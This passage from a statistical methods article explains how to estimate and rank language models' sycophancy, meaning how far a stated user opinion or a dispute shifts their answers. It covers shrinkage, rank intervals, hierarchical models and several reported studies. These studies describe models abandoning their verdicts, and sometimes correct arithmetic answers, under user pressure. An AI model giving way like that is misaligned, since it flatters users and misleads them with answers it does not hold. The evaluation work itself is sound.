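| 0.50 | 75% | 48 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 28 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 6 |

Even the level scores, with a reliability of 0.95, put 14 pairs of models in the wrong order. Many of these mistakes will involve nearly equal models and matter little to a buyer. At a reliability of 0.28, mistakes can also involve models far apart in the table.

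### Comparing two models' contrasts

A buyer choosing between two models needs the difference between their contrasts, which carries the errors of four level scores. In the 20-model example, each contrast has an error variance of 10.5, so the standard error of the difference is √(10.5 + 10.5) = 4.6 points, unless using the same items cancels some of the error. An observed gap has to be at least 9 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The true gaps between models have a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, and about one pair in ten would have an observed gap that large. Even with an observed gap of 9 points, there is a 15% chance that the two models are in the wrong order, because large true gaps are rare in this panel.

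Testing each model separately can't replace this calculation, because the user's opinion can have a significant effect on one model and no significant effect on another even when the two are equally sycophantic. Suppose both have a true contrast of 8 points, measured with a standard error of 3.2. Each has a 69% chance of a significant result, so exactly one of the two would appear sycophantic in 42% of such comparisons.

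Gelman and Stern (2006) warned against this mistake, noting that even large changes in significance levels can correspond to small, non-significant changes in the quantities being measured. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example in which results with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 are only 1.5 standard errors apart, although the first looks like strong evidence and the second like none. If the results came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be about 1.1 times its standard error, which could easily be chance.

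Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested the differences between models directly. They gave three models the age, party identification and four other characteristics of 340 people from the US General Social Survey, and asked the models to predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. Each contrast was the change in prediction quality when the prompt changed, for example from a casual description of the person to a formal survey record. To compare two models, they drew 10,000 random samples with replacement from the 340 people. In each sample, they calculated both models' contrasts on the same people, then took the difference.

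On a question about confidence in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers by 0.078, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the interval excluded zero. Gemini 3 Flash's gain was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two gains was 0.039, which was not distinguishable from zero either. The separate results alone would have suggested a difference between the models that the direct test did not support.

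The direct test found differences in how well the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers. The formal prompt moved Claude's predicted distribution further from the real one and moved the other two models' predictions closer to it. Both of Claude's differences from the other models remained significant after correction for the number of tests. After this correction, 9 of 24 differences between models were significant for the overall distribution, compared with 2 of 24 for individual agreement.

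Huang and Lee's intervals account for the sampling of survey respondents but not for variation between runs of the models. When they repeated the prompts one to two months later, the formal prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's agreement by 0.125, compared with 0.057 in the first run. The change between runs is larger than the original difference between any two of the three models on this contrast, so even the direct test probably understates the uncertainty.

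### Rank intervals, probabilities and tiers

Evaluators can show how uncertain a ranking is by giving each model a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes how to build these intervals from pairwise tests between models. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. A 95% interval should miss the true rank at most 5% of the time. The evaluator can require this for each model separately or, more strictly, for all models at once.

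In the 20-model example, finding rank intervals that hold for all the models at once requires testing all 190 pairs. A simple correction for that many tests raises the threshold to 3.65 standard errors, or 16.7 points. The observed contrasts typically span only 14 points, so no pair would differ by enough to pass, and every model's rank interval would run from 1 to 20. For the level scores in one condition, the threshold is 11.8 points and the scores typically span 38, so the same procedure would separate many of the models.

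More data usually narrows these intervals, but *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) points out that this isn't true of every kind. A *confidence interval* describes uncertainty about a model's average performance, while a *prediction interval* describes how much its rank varies from task to task and may stay wide however much data the evaluator collects. If one model gives way most to polite suggestions and another to angry objections, their ranks will change with the type of pressure, and a longer test won't show which is more sycophantic in general.

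A buyer who wants to avoid the worst model may find a probability more useful than an interval. In the 20-model example, the model with the highest observed contrast has only about a 23% chance of really being the one most affected by the user's opinion. Its expected true rank is about fifth. Calling it the most sycophantic model in the panel would probably be wrong, although that model is still the best single guess.

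Xu and colleagues estimated such probabilities for SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly drawing 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and ranking all 173 models on each draw. They drew fewer than 500 because the usual method, which draws as many tasks as the test contains, can fail when models are nearly tied. The two models that shared first place each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the next model came first in 26%. They then grouped the models into tiers, starting from the top and adding models to a tier as long as the rank intervals of all its members shared at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 models.

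Economists have sorted employers into tiers by a contrast much like those in audits of language models. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 large US employers using an experiment with about 84,000 fictitious job applications, half with distinctively white names and half with distinctively Black ones. The contrast was the gap in how often an employer contacted the two groups. The estimates for individual firms were noisy, even with up to 1,000 applications each.

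They gave putting two firms in the wrong order four times the weight of putting them in the right order. For a single pair, this means ranking one firm above the other only if the probability of being right is above 80%, and otherwise giving both the same grade. They applied this rule to all the firms at once, taking each firm's industry into account, and got four grades. They expected about 5% of all pairs to be in the wrong order. Their published figures imply that about 37% were in the right order and 58% were tied. The grades still separated firms that differed greatly. Firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while those with the best grade showed very small gaps.

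With the same 80% threshold, an evaluator in the 20-model example could order two models only if their observed contrasts differed by at least 7.3 points, as they do in about one pair in six. Such a test could support at most two or three tiers. A regulator who considers false accusations especially harmful could set the four-to-one cost ratio higher.

### Models that really are exceptional

Shrinkage assumes that an extreme score is partly luck, so it tends to pull the score of a model that really is extreme too far towards the average. The textbook chapter shows this with a simulation of the baseball data, using 90 attempts per player. Shrinkage made the estimates worse for 4 of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst. For Clemente, whose true average was set at 0.346, the typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077, and all 1,000 shrunken estimates were too low. If the group were cancer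 drugs instead of baseball players, hiding the best one could be a serious mistake, as could hiding the most dangerous model in a safety test.

The objection is weak for the model with a contrast of 15 points, because the top score in a panel of 20 with no exceptional members would typically be about 15 anyway. It would be strong for a model with a contrast of 30 points, nearly six standard deviations above the average of the observed scores. The formula would still shrink that score to 14.1, because such a large true contrast is practically impossible under the assumed normal distribution.

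A distribution with heavier tails avoids this. For example, the evaluator could assume that 95% of models come from the original distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 5% from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The observed contrast of 15 would then shrink to 10.3, almost as before, but the contrast of 30 would shrink only to 27.9. But 20 models provide very little information about how common exceptional ones are, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's assumption. Kline and colleagues had data on 97 firms, which was enough to estimate the shape of the distribution.

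Efron and Morris proposed a simpler safeguard, which limits how far shrinkage can move any estimate. The textbook chapter's version sets the limit at one standard error. This reduced the typical error for Clemente from 0.077 to 0.056 and kept most of the benefit for the other players. In the 20-model example, the limit would stop the contrast of 15 points from falling below 11.8.

Collecting more data on the suspect model, if feasible, is better than any of these adjustments. With 4,000 items per condition instead of 400, the reliability of that model's contrast would rise to 0.79. If the observed contrast were still 15 points, the estimate would be 13.5 instead of 9.9, and the evaluator would have good evidence that the model was unusual.

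If the evaluator already knows that a model is different, for example because its developer trained it to agree with users, that model belongs in a separate group with its own mean. A baseball fan would likewise not have grouped Clemente, a past league leader, with 17 ordinary hitters. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they could call any model with an extreme result a special case and exempt it from shrinkage.

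## Hierarchical models of individual responses

Shrinking a contrast score requires knowing its reliability, which depends on the length of the test. A hierarchical model uses the individual answers instead of the average scores. It estimates each language model's contrast, the spread of contrasts across the panel, and the noise in single answers together, so adding questions makes the estimate of the spread more precise without changing the quantity being estimated.

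### A model of every response

Rouder and Haaf proposed a model of this kind in 2019 for experiments such as the Stroop task. For each trial by person i:

response time = α(i) + x × θ(i) + error

Here α(i) is the person's general speed and θ(i) is their Stroop effect, the extra time they need when the word and the colour conflict. The variable x is +½ on trials with a conflict and −½ on trials without one, so a person's expected response times in the two conditions differ by θ(i). The error varies randomly from trial to trial, with variance σ²(e). At the second level, which describes the group, the effects θ(i) follow a normal distribution with variance σ²(θ), and the general speeds follow another.

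An observed contrast is the difference between two averages of L trials each. Each average has an error variance of σ²(e)/L, so:

variance of observed contrasts = σ²(θ) + 2σ²(e)/L

reliability = σ²(θ) ÷ [σ²(θ) + 2σ²(e)/L]

Only σ²(θ) describes the people, while the other term depends on how long the experimenter kept them in the laboratory. In the 20-model example, σ²(e) is 0.7 × 0.3, or 2,100 square points, and the true spread is 2 points:

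| Items per condition | Spread of observed contrasts (points) | Reliability | Mean contrast ÷ observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 3.8 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| 4,200 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 1 | 4.0 |

Two evaluators who gave tests of different lengths to the same panel would therefore publish different reliabilities and standardised effects. Rouder and Haaf call such figures *importable*, because they do not carry over to other studies. The values in the last row are *portable*, and the hierarchical model estimates them from a test of any length.

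The hierarchical model can separate true differences from error because trials by the same person in the same condition differ only through error. The variation among those trials gives σ²(e), and the model attributes any variance beyond what error would produce to true differences. When everyone completes the same number of trials, this is close to the subtraction that gave 14.5 − 10.5 = 4 square points for the 20 language models. The hierarchical model also handles unequal numbers of trials and shows how uncertain the result is.

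### Reanalysing the Stroop data

To study retest reliability, Rouder and Haaf gave each person one effect per session:

effect in session 1 = ν(1) + ω(i) − γ(i)

effect in session 2 = ν(2) + ω(i) + γ(i)

The terms ν(1) and ν(2) are the group averages in the two sessions, ω(i) is what the person shows in both, and γ(i) is their own change between them. The correlation between the true effects is then:

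[σ²(ω) − σ²(γ)] ÷ [σ²(ω) + σ²(γ)]

An ordinary retest correlation estimates the same fraction with 2σ²(e)/L added to the denominator, so trial noise makes it too low.

They applied this to the Stroop data that Hedge and colleagues had collected, first using one block of trials from each session and then all of them:

| Data from each session | Ordinary correlation | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
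| One block, 48 trials per condition | 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.36) | 0.31 (−0.32 to 0.82) |
| All blocks | 0.55 | 0.72 |

With one block, the ordinary 95% interval excludes the 0.55 that the full data gave. That interval may be accurate for scores from 48 trials, but it is misleading if read as a property of the task. The hierarchical model's interval is so wide that it rules out very little, which fairly reflects how little one block can show. Chance also helped make the one-block correlation as low as 0.10. If the true correlation is 0.72 and five blocks per session give 0.55, one block should give about 0.28.

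The hierarchical model also improved the estimates for individual people. Rouder and Haaf used one block to predict each person's average effect over all ten blocks. The raw one-block means had a typical error 1.62 times as large as that of the hierarchical estimates.

Spearman's attenuation formula gave values similar to the hierarchical model's, because both make the same assumption about noise. An evaluator who only wants a corrected correlation could use the formula, but the hierarchical model also gives an interval and a way to compare hypotheses. For example, the estimated correlation between people's true Stroop and flanker effects was −0.06, and the data supported a version with no correlation more strongly than versions with a partial or perfect one. The two tasks apparently measure different things, and noise alone doesn't explain why their scores are unrelated.

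Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Psychometric Evaluation of Cognitive Control Tasks*, compared classical and hierarchical estimates on a larger set of attention tasks. In the published version, the classical estimates of retest reliability for Stroop response times were 0.79 and 0.93 in the two conditions, but the Stroop effect was again less reliable, at 0.43. With hierarchical models, retest reliability was good to excellent for almost all the tasks.

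Trial noise probably doesn't explain all of that improvement. The Stroop effect had a split-half reliability of 0.82 within a session, so the classical correction would raise 0.43 only to about 0.52. Other assumptions in the hierarchical models, such as the shape of the distributions, may account for some of the rest. Correlations between different tasks stayed low under both methods, so there was no evidence that noise had been obscuring an ability common to the tasks.

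### A logistic model for yes-or-no answers

Language models' answers are often yes or no, so the normal distribution for single responses has to go. A logistic model predicts the log-odds of a "yes" instead. For language model m, item i and wording w (a matched pair of prompts, one for each condition):

log-odds of "yes" = a₀ + a(m) + a(i) + a(w) + a(mi) + a(mw) + x × [b₀ + b(m) + b(i) + b(w) + b(mi) + b(mw)]

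Again x is −½ for the neutral condition and +½ when the user states an opinion. The a terms affect both conditions equally, while the b terms change the effect of the opinion:

| Applies to | Effect on the level | Effect on the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | a₀: average log-odds of agreeing | b₀: average effect of the opinion |
| One language model | a(m): it agrees more readily in general | b(m): the opinion sways it more |
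| One item | a(i): it attracts more agreement | b(i): the opinion is more persuasive on it |
| One wording | a(w): it attracts more agreement | b(w): it applies more pressure |
| One model on one item | a(mi): this model favours "yes" on this item | b(mi): the opinion sways this model more on this item |
| One model with one wording | a(mw): this model favours "yes" with this wording | b(mw): this wording puts more pressure on this model |

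The contrast for language model m is b₀ + b(m). Each kind of term except a₀ and b₀ follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and its own standard deviation, which the hierarchical model estimates. The standard deviation of b(m) is the between-model spread. The terms b(mi) and b(mw) are the item and wording errors in the generalizability coefficient. The hierarchical model has no separate term for sampling noise, because the probability of a "yes" already determines it.

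The design of the test determines which terms the evaluator can estimate. With a single wording, the data can't separate b(mw) from b(m), so the hierarchical model will treat a language model's reaction to one phrase as a true difference. Estimating b(mi) requires several wordings or repeated answers. The term a(mi) accounts for pairing by allowing a language model's answers to the same item to be correlated across the two conditions. Without it, the hierarchical model will usually overstate the noise in the contrast.

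An evaluator should also let a(m) and b(m) correlate. If they are independent, the formula forces the log-odds to have the same variance across language models in both conditions, σ²(a) + σ²(b)/4. Williams and Zimmerman doubted this assumption of equal spread. If the correlation is positive, the log-odds vary more once the user has stated an opinion, and if it is negative, they vary less.

The contrasts are in log-odds. To convert them to percentage points, the evaluator has to predict each language model's agreement rate on every item in both conditions, average the rates over the items, and subtract one condition's average from the other's. Predicting the rates item by item matters when items vary a lot. If the items' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, the log-odds contrast calculated from average rates is about a quarter smaller than the contrast on a typical item.

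### Fitting and checking the model

Most evaluators who fit such models use Bayesian methods. They start with a *prior*, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before they see the data. A computer then draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to how well each set fits both the prior and the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends running four separate chains of draws. It discards the first 2,000 draws of each chain, which the software uses to tune itself, and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000.

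Evaluators then check whether the chains agree. A statistic called R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it should be close to 1.00. The software should report few or no divergences, which are steps where the calculation broke down. Successive draws resemble each other, so evaluators should also check how many independent draws would give the same precision. The HiBayES software includes ready-made statistical models along with recommended checks and plots.

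These checks show that the calculation worked, but a badly chosen model can pass them all. Before collecting data, an evaluator can simulate answers from the prior and see whether they look plausible. Afterwards, they can simulate new tests from the fitted model and compare the spread of contrasts with the spread in the observed data. For a small panel, it is also worth simulating a panel of the same size with a known spread to see whether the model recovers it.

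The draws make it easy to compare two language models. If A has a larger contrast than B in 6,000 of 8,000 draws, the probability that A is more affected is 75%. Luettgau and colleagues instead compare the two models' 95% intervals, counting the models as different if the intervals don't overlap and as equivalent if one lies inside the other. Both rules work poorly for contrasts. In the 20-model example, two unshrunken contrasts would have to differ by about 12.7 points for their intervals to separate, although a difference of 9 points would be significant in a direct test. The second rule is worse, because a model whose contrast is measured so imprecisely that its interval contains all the others would count as equivalent to every other model.

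### Which evaluation tools estimate contrasts

Most hierarchical tools for AI evaluation estimate levels of performance. Two of the three examples in *HiBayES* estimate how accurately Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer coding and reasoning questions. The third includes a contrast, the effect of reasoning effort on success at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues tested o1 and o3-mini at several levels of effort, with 10 attempts per task, and estimated a separate effect for each model at each level of difficulty. More effort helped both models on easy and medium tasks, but only o3-mini on hard ones.

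However, the equations give each of these effects its own mean, with a prior centred on zero, instead of drawing them from a common distribution across language models. The analysis therefore doesn't estimate how much the contrast varies across the panel, and the contrast's reliability depends on that variation. Luettgau and colleagues also report effects near zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, which they had tested only without reasoning. The data contain no information about how more effort would affect these models, so the near-zero estimates come from the prior.

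They found that a statistical model predicted the data better when it included effort and difficulty, which is evidence that these matter. Testing whether language models differ in how much they benefit requires another comparison, between a statistical model with a separate effect for each language model and one with a single effect for all of them. For the logistic model above, that means fitting it with and without b(m).

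Language models tended to get the same result, pass or fail, on every attempt at a given GAIA task. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. Sycophancy tests may also need a beta-binomial model if many of their items are at a floor or ceiling.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with simpler methods on smaller and larger amounts of data. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This is encouraging for contrast scores because the effect is itself a contrast. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, since a strong prior also keeps estimates stable when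 there is little data.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) addresses test prompts that are nearly copies of each other. It groups prompts by similarity of meaning and estimates one success rate per group. On the adversarial tests studied, treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one type of attack, the raw success rates against two small language models were 31% and 21%, but after the correction they were 26% and 24%. These rates are levels, estimated separately for each language model. A contrast would be less affected if similar prompts share only a tendency to attract agreement, because the subtraction cancels that tendency. The problem remains if the user's opinion is also equally persuasive across the similar prompts.

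*Knowing When to Stop*, by Pilditch (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, uses hierarchical models to end a test early, once the 97% interval for a success rate is narrow enough. In nine trials, this would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned answers, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method is also designed for level scores. If an evaluator in the 20-model example stopped each condition when its interval was 5 points wide, the level scores would have a reliability of 0.99, but the contrast would have a reliability of only 0.60 if the errors were independent. The evaluator should instead use the contrast's interval to decide when to stop, and should stop both conditions on the same items so that the answers can still be paired.

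*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the randomness of an agent's runs from differences between tasks, but it too applies this to success rates. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) estimates language models' performance levels and the differences between them with a non-hierarchical Bayesian method. The paper proves that, with a uniform prior, this method ranks language models exactly as plain averages do, so using Bayesian statistics doesn't in itself improve a ranking.

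### Small panels and the choice of prior

A test with hundreds of items contains plenty of information about how much items vary, but ten language models provide only ten contrasts from which to learn the between-model spread. Suppose the observed contrasts of ten models have the same variance as in the 20-model example, 14.5 square points, of which error accounts for 10.5. These are the results under two priors for the spread. Both are *half-normal*, meaning the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero:

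| Scale of the prior | Estimated spread (points) | 95% interval (points) | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in log-odds, about 2 points | 1.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 in log-odds, about 21 points | 2.3 | 0.1 to 6.4 | 0.34 |

The narrow prior has a median of 1.4 points, and the estimate has the same median after fitting, so the data from the ten language models added almost no information. Shrinkage reduces a language model's 7-point lead over the average to 2.4 points under the wide prior and 1.4 points under the narrow one.

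Luettgau and colleagues used the narrow prior for the spread between language models' levels in an example with only two models, so the data contain only one difference between models. Pilditch's priors matter much less because they describe the spread between items, and the tests had about 200 items.

Luettgau and colleagues defend priors by arguing that they make assumptions explicit, so other researchers can criticise them, and that evaluators usually know something in advance, for example from earlier models by the same developer. This is reasonable, but a prior helps readers only if the evaluator shows how much it affects the results. Rouder and Haaf repeated their comparisons of hypotheses under several priors and reported the range of results. An evaluator with ten language models should do the same for the models' spread and ranks.

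### Models from the same developer

The hierarchical model treats the contrasts in a panel as independent draws from one distribution. Language models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so their contrasts may be similar. Suppose a panel contains five models from each of four developers, and the true contrasts of models from the same developer correlate at 0.8. These 20 models then estimate the average contrast about as precisely as 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about five, independent models would.

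Splitting b(m) into a developer effect and a remainder would represent this structure. Each language model's estimate would then shrink towards its developer's average, and each developer's average towards the overall average. But the evaluator would have to estimate the spread between developers from only four of them, so the prior would matter even more.

Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from an older version of a language model as the prior for a newer one. In simulations with related models, this can produce the right ranking after fewer trials. But if the developer had trained the new version specifically to resist users' opinions, the old results would raise the estimate of its sycophancy contrast and hide some of the improvement.

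### Stable effects, imprecise scores

A hierarchical model can give a high reliability even when the test scores rank the models poorly. Suppose the 20 models' true contrasts didn't change between two runs with new items. With enough data, a hierarchical model would estimate the correlation between the true contrasts as 1. But with only 400 items per condition in each run, the scores would have a reliability of 0.28 and put 32% of pairs in the wrong order. The correlation of 1 would mean that there is a stable difference to measure, not that this test measures it well.

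Rouder and Haaf acknowledge this limit, estimating that people's effects in many tasks vary by only 10 to 40 milliseconds once trial noise is removed. To tell people apart within that range, an experimenter would need to measure each effect to within a few milliseconds, which may take several hundred trials per condition. The hierarchical model can't provide that precision without enough trials. When every language model answers the same items, the hierarchical model will also usually leave the ranking largely unchanged, as the shrinkage formula does.

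The hierarchical model removes the dependence on test length, but its estimates still apply only to the population studied. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed*, a commentary on Rouder and Haaf's approach, also stresses this limit of reliability. *Attentional control data collection*, which applies later methods by Rouder and colleagues to many more tasks, describes continuing disagreement among psychologists over how reliable the tasks are and how to estimate their reliability.

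### Shrunken scores in a second analysis

Researchers may use the estimated contrasts in another analysis, for example to see whether larger language models are more sycophantic. Treating the shrunken estimates as ordinary data can give wrong answers. In the 20-model example, the true contrasts have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the shrunken ones have a standard deviation of only about 1. If open-weight models really had contrasts 2 points larger than closed ones, and the evaluator shrank all 20 towards one average, the expected gap between the two groups' shrunken estimates would be about 0.6 points.

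Correlations can go wrong in either direction. Suppose a researcher measures two sycophancy contrasts, each with a true spread of 2 points and an error variance of 10.5, and the true correlation between them is 0.50:

| Scores used | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw contrasts | 0.14 |
| Each contrast shrunk separately | 0.14 |
| Both shrunk together in one hierarchical model | 0.74 |

Shrinking each contrast separately only changes its scale, so the correlation between the contrasts stays as low as before. A joint model uses each contrast to improve the estimate of the other, which pulls the points towards a line and makes the contrasts look more strongly correlated than they are. The researcher should use the correlation that the joint model estimates as a parameter, along with its interval, rather than correlate the shrunken estimates. If the question is about size or developer, that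 variable should likewise go into the hierarchical model as a predictor of b(m).

### The case for simpler methods

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package for small evaluations. Arawjo explains that the package takes a frequentist approach because users find priors hard to set, some Bayesian intervals are wider than necessary, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and some readers expect p-values and confidence intervals. Arawjo adds that generalised linear mixed models, the family that includes the logistic model above, are hard to fit to small evaluation data sets.

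The package favours differences between paired results. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no answers, a frequentist interval by Bonett and Price was more dependable in the worst cases than a Bayesian method for paired data. It also produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. These results are a good reason to use the interval, which needs neither a prior nor a panel, for a single language model's contrast. They don't count against hierarchical models, because the Bayesian method tested did not pool information across a panel. Arawjo also recommends a Bayesian interval for paired ratings on a scale.

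Ranking language models by their contrasts takes an extra step with evalstats. Given 20 models and two conditions, it would compare all 40 combinations in pairs, but none of the 780 pairs would compare two models' contrasts. An evaluator could first subtract one condition's score from the other's on each item and then compare the models on these differences.

Evaluators can also fit hierarchical models by frequentist methods, which don't require a prior for the spread. With few language models, these methods often estimate that the spread is exactly zero. If ten language models had a true spread of 2 points and each contrast had an error variance of 10.5, the estimate would be zero in about 31% of panels. This happens when the observed contrasts vary less than expected from error alone. Shrinkage then gives every language model the same contrast. A Bayesian model avoids an estimate of exactly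 zero, but in a panel this small its estimate depends largely on the prior.

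## Rankings of models on sycophancy

Two sycophancy tests may rank the same models differently because the scores are noisy or because the tests measure different behaviours. More data would reduce the noise, but if the behaviours differ, it would only make the disagreement clearer. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator needs to know how reliable each ranking is as well as how strongly the two correlate, because a correlation near zero is strong evidence of different behaviours only if both rankings are reliable.

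Many comparisons do not report the reliability of their scores. Syco-bench has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, moves towards the user's position, prefers ideas credited to the user, and plays along with delusions. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) reports that scores on these tests correlate below 0.3 across models. The tests may measure separate aspects of sycophancy, but four tests of a single behaviour would also correlate at only 0.3 if each had a reliability of 0.3.

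Ivanov and Africa (2026) created LURE, a test that adds a casual challenge to a realistic conversation about several topics. Huang and Zhang report that LURE's ranking of models correlated at −0.56 with that of SYCON-Bench, which tests whether models hold their position over five turns. With the ten models in LURE, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so it is unlikely that both tests reliably measure the same behaviour. They may measure different behaviours, but without reliability figures, noise in either test could also explain the result.

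### Stating an opinion and disputing an answer

Huang and Zhang's SycoLens protocol varies one part of a sycophancy test at a time. They collected about 760,000 answers from eleven closed models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the main experiment, a model judges whether the narrator's action in a short moral story was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replay the conversation with one added line from the user and ask for a final answer. They measure the effect as how much more often the verdict changes than in a control where that line is deleted.

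The lines belong to two families. An opinion names the opposite verdict, as in "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong". A dispute challenges the answer without naming a verdict, as in "I don't think your answer is right". These are the effects of those two lines on four of the models, in percentage points, over 240 stories:

| Model | Opinion | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
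| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5-mini is the most sycophantic of the four models on the opinion line but one of the least on the dispute line. Averaging the two columns would give GPT-5-mini 21 points and Haiku 17, which would hide that the two models give in to different things.

Huang and Zhang calculated rank correlations across ten of the eleven models. They left out GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study later and changed only 2 of 24,000 answers in its main run. Rankings based on the three opinion lines, which differ in how confident the user sounds, correlated at 0.82 on average. Rankings based on the three civil disputes correlated at 0.88. The average correlation between a ranking based on an opinion line and one based on a dispute was −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.21.

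Noise can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the correlations within each family too. If opinions and disputes measured the same behaviour, then with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.88 their rankings should correlate at about √(0.82 × 0.88), or 0.85, by the attenuation formula. Correcting the observed correlation for unreliability barely changes it and raises the upper end of its interval only to 0.25.

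Shared errors might have inflated the correlations within families, but they should have raised those between families too, since every effect, for opinions and disputes alike, uses the same stories and subtracts the same control. Huang and Zhang repeated the comparison on 80 new stories, with a paraphrase of every line. The average correlation within families again exceeded the average between families, this time by 0.65, compared with 0.86 originally. The models' rankings on each original line were similar on the old and new stories, with correlations from 0.74 to 1.00.

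The interval around −0.01 reflects only the choice of stories. If these ten models are a sample from a larger population, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.63. Opinions and disputes could therefore be moderately related among other models, although a correlation of 0.85 would still be very unlikely.

### Changes within one family

The top of the ranking can change a lot even with a correlation of 0.82. Haiku had the largest effect, 36 points, when the user's opinion was hesitant, but it fell to sixth, with 11 points, when the user claimed to be certain. GPT-5-mini had the largest effect when the user was fairly confident, and Sonnet 5 had the largest when the user was certain. The main shifts are too large to be explained by chance variation in the stories. For example, Haiku's effect fell by 21 points between the hesitant and fairly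 confident lines, with an interval from 17 to 26.

In the published effects, the variation left after removing each model's average and each line's average has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The models' average effects have a true standard deviation of about 9 points. A ranking from one confidence level would therefore have a generalizability coefficient of about 81/(81 + 36), or 0.69, as a measure of susceptibility to such opinions in general. Averaging the three levels would raise it to about 0.87.

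Simple rewording mattered less for opinions than for disputes. Using an earlier version of the fairly confident opinion changed the effect by no more than 1 point for eight of the ten models. Using an earlier version of the dispute "I don't think your answer is right" changed Sonnet 5's effect by 20 points. The model rankings from the two versions correlated at 0.93 for the opinion but only 0.61 for the dispute.

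### The answer format

In the results so far, models gave a short free reply that ended with a verdict. When Huang and Zhang asked for "yes" or "no" instead, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose from −0.01 to 0.65. Part of this agreement comes from a bias towards one word, so the rise does not by itself show that the two families measure the same behaviour.

The researchers asked some questions as "was the action wrong?" and others as "was the action acceptable?". A model that changes its verdict from acceptable to wrong should switch to "yes" on the first and "no" on the second. Pressure made many models more likely to say "no" to both, by as much as 26 points for Sonnet 4.6. Such a model seems to give way more when a changed verdict requires a "no". Averaging the two phrasings removes this bias only if "no" answers can increase on both, which they can't when a model already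 answers "no" almost every time. When Huang and Zhang counted only the phrasing in which a changed verdict requires a "yes", the correlation was 0.34, and they report a range of 0.34 to 0.65.

Disputes also had weaker effects with yes-or-no answers. Haiku's effect under "I don't think your answer is right" fell from 21.7 points in free replies to 4.2. The average correlation within the dispute family fell from 0.88 to 0.55, so noise may account for more of the disagreement in this format than in the original one. Rankings by opinion lines were fairly stable across formats, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.30 to 0.63 for rankings by dispute lines. Switching a dispute-based sycophancy benchmark from free replies to multiple choice could therefore be enough to change its ranking of models.

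### How many questions a model is undecided about

Before the test, Huang and Zhang asked each model about every story 21 times. A fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where at least 4 of the 21 answers disagreed with the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. For the dispute, the difference was about 37 points.

These undecided stories are too few to account for most of the total effect. Each model gave the same answer all 21 times on between 175 and 223 of the 240 stories. For the three models that opinions moved most, these settled stories produced 53% to 60% of the total effect. Sonnet 5 changed its verdict about 92 points more often on its ten most undecided stories, but these contributed only about 15% of its score.

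The mix of settled and undecided questions can change a ranking even when models respond to pressure in the same way. Suppose an opinion raises the rate of changed verdicts by 10 points on questions a model has settled and by 50 points on questions where it is undecided. A model that is undecided on 10% of the questions would score 14 points, and one that is undecided on 30% would score 22. With enough questions, this 8-point gap would be perfectly reliable, but it would measure how often the models are undecided rather than how they respond to a user. The stories on which different models were undecided overlapped only weakly, so it would be hard to choose a set that is equally difficult for every model.

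### Correcting a mistake or giving in

The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, in which the model has to say whether a counter is above or below a threshold after many steps. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion against the model's answer, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points. Haiku did the opposite, abandoning correct answers more often by 16.5 points.

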